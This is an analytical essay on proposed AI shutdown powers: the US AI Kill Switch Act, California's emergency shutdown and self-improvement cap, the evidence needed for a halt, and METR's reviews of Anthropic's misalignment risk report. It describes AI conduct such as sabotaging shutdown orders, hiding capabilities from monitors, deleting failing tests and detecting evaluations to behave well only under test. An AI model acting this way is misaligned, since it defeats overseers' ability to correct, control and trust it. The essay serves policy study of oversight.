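### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 is the only one of the four that exists as a bill. Its sponsors wanted developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out this procedure:

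1. A developer reports a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
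4. The developer carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns users. CISA checks that it has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The developer has 60 days from the order to take the case to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

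A covered incident is one of four things happening outside testing:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

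Only the item about deaths and damage has a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. An official who wanted an excuse could probably find a covered incident involving almost any popular model. The main restraint would then be the proportionality requirement, which a court might not consider for weeks.

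Yet the bill gives the Secretary no power to act on a danger before something has happened. If government testers found that a model helped novices make a virus, that would not be a covered incident, and the Secretary could not order anything. Another part of the bill, which refers to "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", tells CISA to consider requiring developers to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. But that part covers what developers must be able to do, not what the Secretary can order. Adding the same phrase to the Secretary's power to give orders would close much of the gap.

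The exclusion of testing has drawn criticism because the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* says the bill leaves out the incidents that led to it. The bill's text is less clear than the article suggests. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A model that has reached the open internet is no longer in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could say that the break-in happened outside the test. The developer could answer that it was still running "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle this by excluding only what happens inside a sealed test environment.

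An order also has no expiry date. The bill does not require the Secretary to review it and sets no conditions for lifting it. Suppose a developer obeys an order, loses its appeal and repairs the model on day 90. By then its 48-hour and 60-day periods have both ended. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the bill gives it no way to demand a fresh decision.

Two other parts of the order power are loosely defined. The Secretary's order "may include" stopping or restricting a model, and that wording might also allow an order to retrain the model by a named method, which would be a direction rather than a halt. The Secretary could also order a developer to suspend an account or user the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. A covered incident would have to come first, but the bill does not ban choosing accounts for political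 reasons.

A developer just over the bill's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the $20 million daily penalty would ruin it. But a developer earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still make money. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against such a company, but linking the fine to revenue, as Anthropic suggests, would be simpler.

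The threshold would exclude a developer with no revenue yet, however dangerous its first model. The definition may also exclude a company that only publishes open weights, because the bill covers those who offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". CISA could change the definitions by rule and would have to update them every year.

Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

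### California: an emergency shutdown and a cap

Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that included a kill switch in 2024. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order. California's Government Operations Agency then prepared the November recommendations with four outside experts and the state's emergency office.

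The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations cover more of a developer's work than H.R. 9917 does, because they apply to a model before anyone has used it.

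California also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If developers could still improve their models in other ways, a cap would be a partial halt under the choice test, like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production. It would be unusually intrusive because it would restrict how a company does its research, not just what it sells. If AI already did most of that research, a strict cap might leave the company no practical way to continue. Supporters describe the proposal differently. The governor's office calls it an authority to cap, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the full report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, called it a ban.

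The state could not use these powers until its legislature created them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already had. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, so a state order would be harder for them to escape than a British one. But Congress could override a state law, and OpenAI recommends in its blueprint that Congress do so for frontier safety.

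### Is a kill switch itself a danger?

The opinion article in CyberScoop calls the mandatory shutdown mechanism a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and attackers then look for. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access to them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. As AI agents spread into banks, power grids and water systems, anyone who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could disrupt all of them at once.

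The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, because the chip gave the government a key it would not otherwise have had, whereas H.R. 9917 would leave the switch with the developer and let the government order its use. Developers of closed models already have this switch because they operate the computers that run their models. Anthropic turned off two models within hours in June, and OpenAI built a central system for stopping its jobs without any law requiring it.

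A legal duty might encourage companies to build a single, very fast shutdown mechanism that covers every customer, which would be worth attacking. Someone who gained control of it could stop a hospital's software, though that would not by itself reveal the hospital's records. CISA's rules could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, or by requiring a fallback to an earlier model. The bill already tells CISA to consider fallbacks and the risk to critical infrastructure.

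The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its developer out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The article argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The scenario is a better argument against waiting for an incident before ordering a halt, because no order would help once the developer had lost control. An overseer would therefore need to be able to act on earlier signs.

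The CyberScoop contributor also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can switch it off. Many probably already worry about this after the June order. A statute that allowed halts only in narrow circumstances, and allowed appeals, could reassure them somewhat, but H.R. 9917 as written might not. The contributor prefers compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. Red-teaming would find more dangers, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about them.

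Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, make the more basic complaint that lawmakers have not made clear who could order a halt, what it would shut off or when it would be justified. They cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. With that much public support, Congress could easily create the power first and leave its conditions for later.

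### How much evidence should a halt require?

An invented example shows how the strength of the evidence and the length of a halt depend on each other. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models have a serious flaw. A test raises an alarm for 80% of the flawed models, and also, by mistake, for 10% of the sound ones. After an alarm, the overseer can halt the model and have someone else test it again, with the same error rates but independent mistakes. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

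| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance that a model with this result is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One alarm | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Two alarms | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| An alarm, then a clear result | 32 | 882 | 3.5% |

In general, if q is the chance of a flaw before the test, s the share of flawed models that the test catches and f its rate of false alarms, the chance p of a flaw after one alarm is:

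p = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

Even after an alarm, then, the model is probably fine. Whether to halt it depends on what is at stake. Suppose that the flaw would cause a loss of $5 billion, that a month's halt costs $200 million, and that the halt would avert half the loss, because the developer might or might not find the fault in time. If C is the cost of the halt, L the loss and a the share of it that the halt averts, halting pays when:

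p > C / (aL)

Here that is $200 million divided by $2.5 billion, or 8%. One alarm gives 14%, so the month's halt is worthwhile.

Suppose instead that the overseer wanted a six-month halt straight away, at a cost of $1.2 billion, and that this would avert the whole loss. The halt would be worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw were above 24%, so one alarm would not justify it, but two would. If the second test is clear, as it would be about four times in five, the chance of a flaw falls to 3.5%. That is too low to justify even a one-month halt, and the overseer should let the model return. A short halt with a retest can therefore be justified on evidence too weak for a long one, and the overseer can use the result to decide whether to extend the halt or end it.

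The answer is quite sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Chance of a flaw after one alarm | Chance needed for a month's halt | Does the halt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 8% | Yes |
| Only 1% of models are flawed | 7.5% | 8% | No, but only just |
| False alarms for 20% of sound models | 7.5% | 8% | No, but only just |
| The halt costs $400 million | 14% | 16% | No, but only just |
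| The halt averts a tenth of the loss | 14% | 40% | No |
| The loss would be $50 billion | 14% | 0.8% | Yes |

A halt might avert only a tenth of the loss if attackers could switch to a rival's model, the concern behind Hoefer's incremental-risk standard.

With a $50 billion loss, the chance needed to justify a halt falls below the 2% that applies to every model before testing, so the calculation favours stopping every model until someone has examined it. People who believe losses could be that large have a reason to want approval power as well as halt orders.

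The retest is less informative if it isn't independent of the first test. If the second team reuses the first team's prompts, a sound model that failed once will often fail again. Suppose half of those sound models fail the retest, along with 90% of the flawed ones. A model that fails both tests then has a 23% chance of being flawed, which is just too low to justify the six-month halt. A law should therefore require a different team and different methods for the retest, which would be easier if more than one body could test frontier models.

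### Matching the length of a halt to its trigger

H.R. 9917 is strict about when a halt can start and lax about how long it can last, which is the wrong way round for dangers that testing reveals. It doesn't allow a halt on a single alarm, but after an incident it allows a halt of any length. A law based on the example would let the overseer order a halt on one credible alarm, but only for a few weeks, and would require a retest in that time. To extend the halt, the overseer would need new evidence and someone else's agreement. Britain's interim suspensions of doctors work in much the same way.

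The law would also have to stop the overseer from ordering one short halt after another on the same evidence. The simplest rule is that an order lapses unless a court or independent panel renews it, and that a new order requires new evidence. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the model goes back into use. That default could let a flawed model return, but it gives the government a reason to find enough reviewers. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, the halt stays in place if the Secretary does not act.

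In the example, six out of seven halts after a single alarm would stop a sound model. That error rate is tolerable when halts are short, but it would look terrible in the press, and officials who kept losing appeals might stop ordering halts. It would help if they saw a cancelled order as Lady Black saw a cancelled prohibition notice, as no criticism of the official. Developers would bear the losses from mistaken halts. H.R. 9917 offers them no compensation, and paying it would make officials more cautious about ordering any halt, including the one in seven that would stop a flawed model.

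Anthropic's provisional remedies come closest to this arrangement, since they would take effect quickly and lapse unless a court supported them. They would still need a way to act on a government tester's alarm, but "cabined discretion" would exclude such alarms.

### How good is the evidence likely to be?

The example assumes that the overseer knows the error rates. Nobody has reliable figures for frontier models, and the Institute for Security and Technology finds no accepted way to measure the danger of loss of control or recursive self-improvement. An outside review of one developer's safety case gives the best indication of the information an overseer would have.

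In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In METR's October review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

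This could not reassure an overseer for long, because a reason that depends on limited capabilities weakens with each new model. A lack of alarms is also weaker evidence of safety if the tests might have missed the problem. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, which matters because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

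Suppose that flawed models in the invented example often detect the retest, so that it catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. A clear result after an alarm then leaves a 10% chance of a flaw, not 3.5%. That is still above the 8% threshold for a month's halt, so the overseer should not lift the halt on that result alone.

METR's review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes, mostly of wording, but readers have to trust both organisations about that. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An overseer working only from published documents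 would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and thought the report had understated how much progress was accelerating. California's cap would depend on this kind of judgement. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line the developer drew, the state should expect a dispute whenever it tries to enforce the cap.

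Under Anthropic's framework, neither review would have let an agency halt a model for being dangerous, because both judged the risk to be low. The October review might have let it act because the evaluator had insufficient access, which is one of the four violations. The framework would entitle an evaluator to use the developer's most capable models and to get reasonable answers to its questions, but METR had worked from a document. The agency could have sought to block further deployments until someone did a proper evaluation, much as the FDA can hold a drug trial on similar grounds. An agency can show that an evaluator lacked access far more easily than it can show that a model is dangerous.
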